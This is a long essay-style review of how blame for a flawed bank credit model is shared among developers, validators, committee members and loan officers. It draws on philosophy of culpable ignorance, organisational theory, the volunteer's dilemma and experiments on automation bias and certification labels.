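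Most people would probably blame both, but some philosophers would blame neither. Volitionists, including Michael Zimmerman and Rosen, argue that ignorance excuses unless it results from an earlier act for which the person is to blame. She is to blame for that act only if she knew it was wrong or was to blame for not knowing, and so on. The regress can end only in an act she performed while consciously believing that, all things considered, she should not. Such acts are rare, so volitionists conclude that much ordinary blame is mistaken.

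The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the replies to this argument into four types. The five views apply to the treasurer as follows.

| View | When a person is to blame | Reader | Non-reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volitionism | She consciously did what she believed was wrong, then or earlier | Not to blame if she sincerely thought monitoring was enough | To blame only if she knew it was wrong to leave the report unread |
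| Weakened internalism | A belief at the back of her mind, or awareness of a real risk, can be enough | To blame if she saw that borrowers faced a real risk | To blame if she knew, even vaguely, that voting without reading was risky |
| Epistemic vice | Her ignorance came from vices such as laziness or arrogance | To blame if overconfidence explains her faith in monitoring | To blame if laziness or lack of curiosity explains the unopened report |
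| Quality of will | Her conduct showed too little regard for other people | To blame if she gave the borrowers' interests too little weight | Views differ, but to blame if she left it unread out of indifference |
| Capacitarianism | She knew, or she should and could have known | To blame, since she knew the relevant facts | To blame, since she had the report, a week and the ability to understand it |

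The reader has less of an excuse on most views than on volitionism because she knew the facts and was wrong only about whether they made her vote unacceptable. Her belief that monitoring would be enough might have been reasonable if defaults built up slowly and the bank could act on the first bad quarter. But monitoring compares predictions with defaults that have already happened, so it could not protect the first borrowers to default. A treasurer should understand this, so her faith in monitoring looks more like wishful thinking than an honest error.

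Philosophers disagree more sharply about the person who did not read the report. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, contrasts volitionism with attributionism, on which people are to blame for their ignorance whenever it results from a lack of moral concern. Attributionists would blame a treasurer who did not care what happened to borrowers, but perhaps not one who cared and forgot to read the report. Capacitarians would blame the forgetful treasurer too. They appeal to cases like George Sher's story of a mother who leaves her dog in a hot car while she sorts out a long dispute at her children's school. She loves the dog and had no reason to expect a delay, but most people still think she is to blame for forgetting it. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, argues that volitionists define control too narrowly.

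Capacitarianism seems to fit a signatory best, because reading the report was a large part of the job the bank gave her on the committee. It also allows for real excuses. If the report ran to 400 pages and arrived the night before the vote, she could not have been expected to find the limit, though she could have asked for a delay. Under volitionism, awkwardly, a signatory can often avoid blame by never wondering whether she ought to read the file. Volitionists accept that their view overturns many everyday judgements, so this result does not refute it, but it is a good reason to look for an alternative.

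The loan officer has an excuse on all five views, because she had no report to read, did not suspect that anything was wrong and did not lack concern for the baker. This conclusion is much safer than any verdict on the person who did not read the report, since it does not depend on which theory of ignorance is right.

### Whether more people means less blame for each

The treasurer could also argue that she had only one of the five votes. Thompson rejects the two usual responses to the problem of many hands, which are to hold either the person at the top or the whole group responsible. He judges each person separately, and holds someone responsible if they were a cause of the outcome and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

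If the committee decides by majority and all five members vote yes, it is hard to show that any one of them caused the approval. The treasurer can say that the model would have passed without her vote. Jiang and Naumov's definition would excuse all five members on these grounds, but Thompson thinks the excuse is self-defeating, because each member could point to the others in the same way and nobody would be responsible for a decision they all made. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of other actions sufficient for the same result. Whichever two of the five yes votes are set aside, each of the remaining three is necessary for a majority, so by this test every yes vote is a cause.

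Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more precisely. It is easier to say who approved the model for large floating-rate loans against the validator's advice than who caused "the bank's losses on small-business loans". He criticizes the commission on the September 11 attacks, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals and cited a "failure of imagination". He argues that this weakened its recommendations because nobody could tell which offices needed to change. A bank that blamed the baker's loss on "weak model culture" would similarly struggle to decide whether to replace the committee's members or its rules.

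In 1985 Zimmerman argued that responsibility is not divided among the people who share it. On his view, if every yes vote is a cause, the treasurer cannot claim that she bears only a fifth of the responsibility. Suppose one treasurer can approve the model alone, while another needs a colleague's signature and gets it. Both have read the same warning and sign for the same reasons. Zimmerman would hold the second treasurer no less responsible than the first, because her responsibility depends on what she did and knew, and the colleague changes neither.

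One can object that the second treasurer did less, since her signature was not enough to approve the model. Zimmerman replied that every action depends on other conditions, and that it makes no difference if one of them is another person's decision. This is not entirely convincing, because we normally treat a colleague's free decision differently from a background condition such as the bank being open. But even if the objection succeeds, it does not show that responsibility is a fixed amount divided among the people involved. If a faulty automatic check that passes every model replaced the colleague, the treasurer's signature would still be only half of what approval needs. So if she is less responsible, it is because she contributed less, not because someone else is responsible too.

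If a committee has fifty voting members and no single vote matters much, each member may have less control over the decision, but would still have to explain voting for something harmful.

### When the bank itself is responsible

Thompson concedes that after a large disaster, the harm can exceed what the people involved can fairly answer for, even when their faults are added together. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can then be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options on the evidence, and has enough control to act on its judgement. A bank with a working approval committee plausibly meets these conditions.

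*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes how a committee can reach a decision that none of its members accepts. A bank's five-member committee might vote separately on whether a model's data, method and monitoring plan are good enough. Two members reject only the data, two others reject only the method, and the fifth rejects only the monitoring plan. The data and the method each pass by three votes to two, and the monitoring plan passes by four to one. The bank approves the model, although every member thinks it unacceptable. The bank seems to have made a judgement that nobody in it made.

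Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees have proved that there is no perfect way to avoid this kind of result. As *Higher-Order Responsibility* summarises their theorem, if such a procedure leaves no responsibility gap and does not fragment responsibility by making different people answer for different features of the decision, one person must be dictating the outcome. This supports having a single named approver, but a bank that does so loses the protection of having several people decide.

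Pettit also discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found failings throughout the company, but the judge threw out the manslaughter cases against individual employees. Communication inside the company was so poor that prosecutors could not prove the defendants knew about earlier incidents in which ships had sailed with open doors. The company's poor organisation therefore excused its employees, much as the loan officer is excused when a report is never forwarded.

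Individuals may still have been responsible. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think Pettit is too quick to conclude otherwise in cases of this kind. Somebody tolerated the poor communication, and at the bank somebody chose to count votes on each criterion separately. Thompson would trace responsibility to the people who had the authority and knowledge to repair a defective structure and did not. He admits that this search can fail too, because many people design an organisation over many years and some of them have left. He therefore proposes appointing someone now to watch for structural defects, so that next time it will be clear whose job it was.

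The bank's responsibility also does not replace that of its staff. A fine can compensate the baker and give the bank a reason to change, whether or not a bank is a moral agent. But if only the bank is responsible, the treasurer who overruled a warning is no more responsible than the loan officer who never saw it, which is hard to accept.

### Models that keep learning

The hypothetical credit model is a fixed formula, so the validator could test the same model that the loan officer later used. If the model adjusted itself after every missed payment, within a few months the loan officer would be using a different model from the one described in the validator's report.

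Matthias thought that learning systems create a responsibility gap. A learning lift system might strand an executive for half an hour and make him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had adjusted its own settings to the building's traffic, and the lift's users did not control it either. Since nobody had enough control, Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame anyone. He added that people cannot inspect what a neural network has learned, only test how it behaves, and that a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors. He concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility no longer cover them.

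Matthias's argument is weaker for a bank because it assumes there is no realistic alternative to a learning machine. Matthias was thinking of tasks like exploring Mars, where a simple program is not enough. A bank can usually lend with a fixed model, or freeze a learning model between validations, so people can answer for choosing to let a model change unchecked. Matthias accepted in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a self-learning lift without properly warning of the dangers. The responsibility gap then covers only the particular error, and people can still be responsible for deciding to run the risk.

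Other critics doubt that the responsibility gap is a new problem. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that it is either the problem of many hands again or a question about whether collectives can be responsible. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, attribute the problem to how we think about responsibility, not to the technology. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage", arguing that AI systems cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate them. That is an incomplete answer to Matthias, who never claimed that the machine was responsible. He worried that the humans might not be either, and a person does not deserve blame just because a machine cannot take it.

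Kiener (2025) argues that the problem is too many responsible people, not too few. He and Baum and colleagues argue that answerability requires only an earlier chance to take precautions, which the developer, the signatories and the owner of a learning model all have. This still leaves a narrower gap in blame. If everyone took sensible precautions and the model still went wrong in a way nobody could have foreseen, several people may owe the borrower an explanation, but none deserves blame.

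Signing an approval might help to settle who must account for a model's errors. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) considers whether people can take responsibility for harm by an AI system by declaring that they do. One proposal is that a military commander must accept in advance liability to blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons under her command do. The paper defends a milder idea, that people can make themselves answerable for harm before or after it occurs. On this view, a treasurer at the bank who signs for a learning model could thereby promise to account for its errors, including those she could not have foreseen. Her signature would not make her blameworthy for them, or relieve the developer or the head of lending of anything they already had to answer for.

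## How a review step can change the behaviour of those around it

A treasurer who has promised to account for a model's errors may read the validation report more carefully, or she may read it less carefully because a specialist has already tested the model and four colleagues will also vote on it. Organisational theory gives reasons to expect either reaction. These theories concern what people do and how responsible they feel, so they are relevant to blame only indirectly, through what people know when they decide.

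### Feeling less responsible for the outcome

In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, the psychologist Bandura (2002) argues that people mostly keep to their moral standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. Moral disengagement is his term for the ways people avoid this self-condemnation without giving up the standards. One way is to displace responsibility by seeing one's own action as an authority's decision. Bandura's main experimental example is Stanley Milgram's obedience research, in which Milgram commanded participants to punish someone with increasing severity and told them he took full responsibility for the consequences.

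An approved model could affect a loan officer in a similar way. If she begins to doubt it, she can tell herself that the committee has accepted the risk. The theory predicts that she will raise fewer doubts about an approved model than about an unapproved one, even when the doubts are equally serious.

The parallel with Milgram is loose, since nobody orders her to approve the baker's loan. Bandura also thought that authorities outside the laboratory rarely accept responsibility so openly and often prefer not to know. He quotes a Secretary of State who told a presidential adviser, "Just tell me what I need to know", and describes officials who don't ask obvious questions. A committee that asks for a ten-minute presentation instead of the validator's report may be doing the same. If so, warnings should become shorter and softer as they are passed up the bank. A researcher could test this by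 comparing validators' reports with the summaries that committees saw.

People can also lose their sense of responsibility when they share a task. Bandura argued that when each person handles one part, they attend to its details and lose sight of what the whole task does. The developer improves the model's fit, the validator runs his tests and the committee's secretary collects five signatures, and perhaps none of them pictures a baker whose repayments have just gone up. The committee's members can also blame one another for most of any harm. The wording of the minutes may help them do so, because "the limit was not adopted" doesn't mention the five people who rejected it. Bandura counted the passive voice without an agent as a way of avoiding responsibility.

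People may still carry out their assigned tasks despite these effects. Bandura distinguished a sense of duty to one's superiors from a sense of accountability for the effects of one's actions, and he thought the best functionaries in a harmful system had a strong sense of duty but felt no accountability. A validator with the same attitude would finish every required test on time but never ask whether the committee had acted on his warning.

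Bandura drew most of his examples from massacres, terrorism and other cruelty, so they may be a poor guide to behaviour in a bank. Someone who trusts a competent review in good faith has no reason to condemn herself, and so no need for moral disengagement. The theory becomes relevant once a person suspects that something is wrong.

### Checks that protect the checker

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argues in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* that an audit is partly a ritual that comforts people who need to trust an organisation, whether or not the auditors could have found much wrong.

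Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, explained why the people carrying out a check might settle for this. He distinguished primary risk, such as the risk that a company's accounts are materially wrong, from secondary risk, the risk that the auditor loses money or reputation. For a validator, the primary risk is that the credit model is unsound, and the secondary risk is that somebody blames them for passing it. Power argued that professionals were devoting more and more effort to secondary risk. Detailed internal controls encourage this because they leave a trail of documents showing who complied. People start to worry about gaps in the trail, which distracts them from the errors the controls exist to catch.

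A validator could manage his secondary risk without hiding anything. He might list forty limitations, most of them trivial, so that he could point to one of them whatever went wrong. The committee would then struggle to spot the one about large floating-rate loans. Power expected auditors' reports to default to standard, defensive wording too. He compared them to university references, which had become so bland that employers hired consultants to research candidates instead.

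People can also grow more confident in a model as reviews accumulate, even if nobody tests it further. A director who hears that the developer, the validator, the internal auditors and the examiner have all done their checks may feel safer than she should, since only the developer and the validator tested the model itself.

Power's lecture is an argument with examples, and he called his look through old accountancy magazines impressionistic, so it does not establish how common defensive checking is. He did not blame the individuals, because protecting themselves is rational if they expect blame for any bad outcome. Urging validators to be braver would therefore probably achieve little unless the bank also changed how it treats them after a failure.

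His later work is more favourable to auditing. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, still held that people who keep producing audit trails come to treat the records as facts about performance, even when they know the records distort it. But he argued that recording a value can also give it practical weight it would otherwise lack. One of his examples is the cost of patient care, which was only an economists' idea until accountants began to record it. Similarly, if a bank counted the borrowers who lost their homes as well as those who defaulted, its committee would have a reason to discuss the lost homes.

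Blame avoidance is the more general tendency to choose whatever will be easiest to defend. *C. Y. A* ("cover your ass"; Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager passes over the best option for the organisation and picks one that protects the manager. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Eighty per cent reported at least one, and 17 per cent said that at least half were defensive. The paper identifies a team's habit of looking for someone to blame as a major cause, though a survey like this can only show a correlation.

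The figures come from volunteers describing their own conduct in one organisation, and the survey was not about models. The true rate may well be higher, since few people like admitting to such decisions. A later study, *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), estimated that defensive decisions cost the organisation it examined 10.8 per cent of its annual revenue in missed opportunities, but described this as a first estimate.

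The 2018 paper opens with managers who have already made up their minds but hire a consulting firm so that they can blame it if things go wrong. The head of small-business lending could misuse a validator in much the same way, just as officials who grant parole to potentially dangerous prisoners often rely on an expert commission to back them up. But people who hand over a decision also give up some of the credit if it goes well. A manager who wants to avoid blame should therefore be keenest on the committee's approval for models that might fail publicly.

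Defensive decisions can also be reckless. Artinger and colleagues give the example of an investment manager who thinks an asset is overpriced but buys it because everyone else is buying. A loan officer faces a similar temptation. She has to write down a reason for overriding the model and defend it later, but she can accept its recommendation without writing anything and say that she used an approved model. She may therefore grant a loan that she thinks is a mistake.

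### How much easing off a second check can survive

Suppose the developer's tests and the validator's tests each catch 80 per cent of the faults in a model, and the validator is as likely to catch a fault the developer missed as any other. The developer misses 20 per cent of the faults and the validator misses a fifth of those, so 4 per cent get past both.

Now suppose the validator trusts the developer and eases off, so that he catches only 40 per cent of the faults she missed. Then 12 per cent of all faults go undetected, which is still fewer than the 20 per cent she would miss working alone at full effort. But if she also relaxes because she expects him to catch her mistakes, and each of them catches only 50 per cent of the faults that reach them, 25 per cent go undetected, which is worse than having one person work at full effort.

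A second check does net harm only if both people become less careful. If either still catches 80 per cent of errors, the pair can't miss more than 20 per cent, however little the other catches. If both become less careful to the same degree, two checks remain better than one until each person catches less than about 55 per cent. Critics of review therefore need to show that developers become careless, as well as that validators rely too heavily on developers' work. Experiments on shared monitoring give some idea of how much less careful people become.

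The assumption of independence probably makes model review look more effective than it is. Suppose that one fault in ten is invisible to both people because they rely on the same ten years of loan records. Each could work as hard as before and still catch 80 per cent of faults overall, but about 11 per cent would get past both, made up of the 10 per cent that neither can see and about 1 per cent that both happen to miss. That is nearly three times the original 4 per cent.

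The arithmetic also holds only if the bank fixes every fault that someone finds. If the validator catches 80 per cent of the faults that reach him but the committee acts on only half of his findings, his review removes only 40 per cent of them, and 12 per cent of all faults survive. The baker lost his house because of a fault that the validator had found but the bank had not fixed.

### Why ten possible checkers can be worse than one

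The volunteer's dilemma is a game in which one person's effort is enough to benefit a whole group, so everyone hopes somebody else will make it. Diekmann (1985) introduced the game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* and connected it with diffusion of responsibility.

Suppose n people could each check a model. Each person who checks loses c in time and effort. If at least one person checks, everybody gains b, which is larger than c. If nobody checks, nobody gains anything. They all choose at the same time, without talking to each other.

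Someone who checks gets b − c for certain. Someone who skips the check gets b unless all the other n − 1 people skip it too. If each of them skips it with probability q, she can expect b(1 − q^(n−1)). When everyone behaves alike, the only stable outcome is one in which checking and skipping are equally attractive:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), so q^(n−1) = c/b, and q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that all n people skip the check is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If checking costs a tenth of what it is worth to each person, so that c/b = 0.1, the results are:

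| People who could check | Chance that any one of them checks | Average number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 6% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 8% |

A group of ten carries out slightly more checks on average than a group of two, but is about eight times as likely to carry out none. Nobody gains by waiting for others to check, because each person's expected payoff is b − c, the same as if she always checked.

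These numbers depend on assuming that people are identical, reason in the same way and cannot coordinate, and that a single check always works. Changing these assumptions can reverse the effect of group size. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) assumes that people dislike not knowing the odds that others will act. Adding people can then make a check less likely at first, but in large enough groups somebody always volunteers. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost of volunteering falls as more people volunteer, as it might if validators shared data and code. A larger group can then do better if the cost is low enough. In experiments, people also tend to volunteer more often than the basic formula predicts.

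Naming one person to do the check removes the problem. If everyone knows that the check is the validator's job, the others leave it to him, and he knows that nobody will check if he doesn't. Checking gives him b − c and not checking gives him nothing, so he checks. In the model, this works without any threat of punishment, because the name alone tells everyone what to expect. A bank that relies only on the PRA's wording about shared monitoring is still in the original game.

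Naming someone to do a check is not enough if the check isn't worthwhile for that person. Most of the benefit of catching the fault in the credit model would have gone to borrowers such as the baker. If the validator's own share of the benefit is worth less to him than the time and effort of checking, he will skip the check even when only he could do it, unless the bank rewards him for checking or penalises him for not checking.

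### When expecting questions makes people think harder

Having other people involved can lead someone to relax or cover themselves, but people who expect to justify their judgements to someone else may also think harder about them. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on when this kind of accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

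They concluded that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares more about how people reach their judgement than about a particular result. Someone who can't guess what the audience wants has to prepare for objections from several sides, so she is more likely to notice weak points in her own reasoning. If she knows what the audience wants, she can just agree, and if she has already committed herself to an opinion, she tends to look for arguments to defend it.

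On this theory, the developer wrote down the gap in her data partly because she expected a validator to ask about it. The committee's situation was less helpful because its members knew how much the bank earned from large floating-rate loans and could easily guess which decision their superiors would welcome.

Accountability seems to affect which information working managers emphasise. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and it could lead them to favour information that was acceptable to the people they answered to. Although simulated, the meeting resembles an approval committee more closely than most laboratory tasks do.

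Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 paper by Tetlock, is much more pessimistic. It treats incident investigations, performance reviews and compliance reports as occasions when people tell a known audience whatever will keep them safe. That is too sweeping, because an investigator's views are not always easy to guess, but it would fit a validator who reported to the head of lending.

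### What makes review encourage care

Power is suspicious of "process" and Lerner and Tetlock recommend judging people by it, but they mean different things by the word. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reports that experimental psychologists have emphasised the benefits of evaluating how people decide, though the chapter also notes blind spots in their research. The helpful kind of process requires a signatory to explain her reasoning to someone who can argue back, whereas Power is worried about a trail of documents showing that each step took place. A treasurer who has to explain how quarterly monitoring would protect the first borrowers to default has to think about those borrowers, but she can initial a box marked "monitoring plan reviewed" without doing so.

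The order of events matters too. If the bank has already announced the new loans when the validator starts work, the head of lending will be defending a commitment. If committee members write down their views before the head of lending speaks, they can't simply adopt his. If the validator runs his own tests before he sees the developer's results, he has less reason to ease off and is less likely to repeat her mistakes.

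Assigning duties to named people solves the volunteer's dilemma, in which each person leaves a task to someone else. But it also makes clear whom to blame, which drives people to write defensive reports. Power argued that organisations and the public should therefore accept that a reasonable judgement can turn out to be wrong. A bank could apply this by judging validators on what they could have found with the time and data they had, and by treating them no worse for delaying a profitable model than for passing one.

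People may also check less if their warnings are ignored. In the volunteer's dilemma, a committee that ignores half of all findings halves the benefit of checking, which would raise a c/b of 0.1 to 0.2. With five possible checkers, the chance that nobody checks then rises from 6 per cent to 13 per cent. A committee that overrules its validators may therefore receive fewer warnings over time.

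## Experiments on deference to automated advice and to other checkers

Experiments can show whether a review step makes people more or less careful. Since the 1990s, psychologists have given participants an automated aid or another checker that is usually right but is set up to be wrong a few times. Hardly any of these experiments involved a model that had passed a formal review. They measure how closely people check a source they have good reason to trust, and a loan officer using an approved model is in roughly that position.

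### Errors of omission and commission

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people on a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

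The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Missing a problem because the aid missed it is called an omission error. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Following wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it, is called a commission error. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

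These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94 per cent. But those who agreed that it had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.66 for commission. This is rare direct evidence of a link between felt responsibility and mistakes, but it is weak because the students answered the question after the task and may have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves.

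The two errors have different implications for blame. If a loan officer sees an eviction notice on a restaurant's door but lends anyway because the model recommends it, she has ignored the evidence she needed. If she overlooks a problem that the model did not flag, she may only have failed to look hard enough. The baker's loan fits neither case well, because the loan officer had no accurate gauge to compare with the model.

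The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and those without it to 83.68. The abstract of the 1999 paper says people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events the aid missed but not of all 100. An approved model could likewise lead loan officers to miss more of its mistakes and still improve the bank's lending.

### Whether the bias persists with newer AI

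People also follow wrong advice from AI. Lab Manager's *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI* describes an experiment in which people made a choice, received a random opinion from an AI and could then change their minds. When the AI's opinion differed from theirs, people switched about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. When it matched theirs, they almost always kept their answer and felt more confident in it. The second result is more worrying for model review, because an approval given without real testing could make a signatory more confident in a decision she had already made.

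*Adjust for Trust* (2025) compared how much people trusted an AI assistant with how they used its advice. Over-reliance, or accepting wrong advice, rose with trust (correlations between 0.50 and 0.78, depending on the task). Under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice, was most common when trust was low (correlations between −0.74 and −0.90). The correlations use averages at each level of trust, so they exaggerate how well trust would predict any one decision.

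Neither study gives a general size for the effect, and there probably isn't one, because the effect depends heavily on the task and on how easily people can spot an error. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, conclude that human oversight of AI "can fail easily". Overseers miss wrong outputs or fail to intervene effectively, and they can add their own errors and biases. Newer systems may make oversight harder, since some act by themselves over many steps and a model's accuracy can drift after a bank or hospital starts using it.

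Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it can misdescribe why people make these errors. The term encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. If an aid changes what people notice, someone can miss a flaw without having decided to trust the aid, and would then be less to blame than the term implies.

### Making people answerable for the result

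If people check less because they feel the aid has taken over part of the job, making them answerable for the result might help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this by making participants answerable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both reduced automation bias. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability in work with automation, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had already reported a benefit among people who saw themselves as accountable in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996).

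Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated flights and varied how accountable the pilots were. Varying accountability made no significant difference to performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

Airline pilots may already be accountable for so much that an experimenter can add little. If so, a new signature line would have little effect on a senior manager who could already lose her job over a bad model, and more on someone who had never expected to be questioned. The link between feeling accountable and checking is harder to interpret, because pilots' conscientiousness may explain both. A bank cannot assume that putting people's names on a form will make them feel accountable, especially if nobody will ask them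 to explain their decision.

Telling people to check has even less effect. In a second experiment, Skitka trained 144 students in one of three ways. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and some that they must. The rest also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions. Only the training about errors helped. It reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 among students who learned only that they could check, but did not reduce omission errors. A sign-off form with the line "I have considered the model's limitations" is a reminder much like the word "Verify".

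### Two people watching the same system

The same experiment tested whether a second person helps. Forty-eight of the students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, both the pilot and co-pilot had to watch for events, but the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind than the students who worked alone. The average across all conditions was 1.85 omission errors out of six. If one partner's misses had been unrelated to the other's, a pair would have averaged only about 0.6. Skitka mentions a similar NASA study in which two-person crews of professional pilots also showed automation bias, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

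Experiments in a simulated chemical plant suggest an explanation. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews two studies that tracked how often people verified automated decisions. People checked less often with a partner than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In one of the studies, they checked so much less that the two partners together did not verify significantly more decisions than one person working alone.

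Of the experimental results, this one should most worry a bank that relies on the PRA's wording about shared monitoring, because its users, owners and validators all monitor the same model at the same time.

### One person checking after another

Most model review is sequential, with the validator starting after the developer has finished, and experiments on sequential checking have had more encouraging results. Cymek ran two experiments, each with about 60 people, who searched blurred images resembling mammograms for the letter E. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. In the other, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first, but Cymek had scripted them to show every target for three-quarters of the session and none after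 that.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Team of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden: targets found, out of 9 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Marks visible: targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| Marks visible: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |

Differences between individuals in how many targets they found were not statistically significant, but in both experiments teams clearly found more than people working alone. With the marks hidden, teams found 71 per cent of the targets, while Cymek calculated that two independent solo inspectors would have found 65 per cent between them.

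First inspectors showed no sign of reducing their effort because someone would check after them. When they knew a partner would see their marks, they spent significantly longer on each image than second inspectors did. They also spent somewhat longer than people working alone, though that difference could be due to chance. Cymek reviews two earlier sets of experiments with similar results. In one, people searching ultrasound images of a copper part found as many flaws when they expected a second inspection as when they did not. In the other, quality-control experiments by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, people in first position did not reduce their effort either.

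These results count against the fear that developers will become careless because they expect a validator to check their work. The second check could do net harm only if that happened. However, students in a laboratory have no launch deadline and no bonus that depends on the model, so developers are probably more tempted to be careless.

The second checker is more of a problem. In Cymek and Manzey's experiments, participants juggling other tasks checked much less in second position when they could see a highly reliable partner's ratings, but not when the ratings were hidden. In a document-checking study that Cymek also describes, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a very reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. The validator most at risk of checking too little is therefore a busy one who can see the results of a developer with an excellent record.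 Even with this reduced checking, Cymek and Manzey's teams caught more defects than people working alone.

The first checker can also be a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and the others received images that a robot had supposedly already checked and marked. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session but omitted five defects in the last quarter. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of these on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. The evidence is thin because it rests on five defects, and the difference is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test.

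The students working after the robot spent as long searching as the others, uncovered as much of each image, and felt as responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suspect that they looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw. If this happens to validators, a bank could not detect it from timesheets or by asking them, because they would sincerely report that they had taken the job seriously.

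Even so, students did better with the robot than without it. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left those marks in place and found about three of the other five, together they caught about 98 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for students working alone.

### What a "certified" label changes

A model that has passed review also comes with someone else's assurance that it is sound. The most similar experiments are on certification labels, and their results conflict on whether a label makes people trust an AI system more.

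Some studies found that certification labels increase trust in AI. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and found that labels increased their stated trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found in three experiments that a simple label increased trust and the intention to use a system, and that a label listing the principles behind it had a stronger effect. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less, so a bank's approval stamp might at least make staff warier of models that lack one.

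Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online adviser invest some of it. The adviser was either a human or one of three versions of an AI system. One version had no assurance, another had a certificate from TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, and the third had a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. Average trust in these versions was, in that order, 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5, and the average investment was about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000. The differences in trust and investment were not significant, though the experiment could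 have missed a modest effect on investment.

The assurances did make people feel they understood the system better. Ratings of their own understanding rose from 2.95 out of 5 with no assurance to 3.16 with the certificate and 3.30 with the proof, yet few participants could have followed such a proof. A similar effect in a bank could be harmful, because a signatory who thinks she understands an approved model has less reason to ask about its limits.

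A larger 2026 experiment, with Wischnewski as lead author, examined how closely people check a certified system. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the paper by the company OwnYourAI, 644 people used an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. Before they tried it, a certificate raised their trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered their vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. After they had used it, the certificate no longer directly affected either measure, and the system's actual reliability mattered much more. The certificate also had a benefit, because it led people to follow an unreliable system's correct advice more often. Participants could quickly learn how good the system was, whereas a loan officer may wait two years to find out whether a borrower defaults, so the first impression could last much longer.

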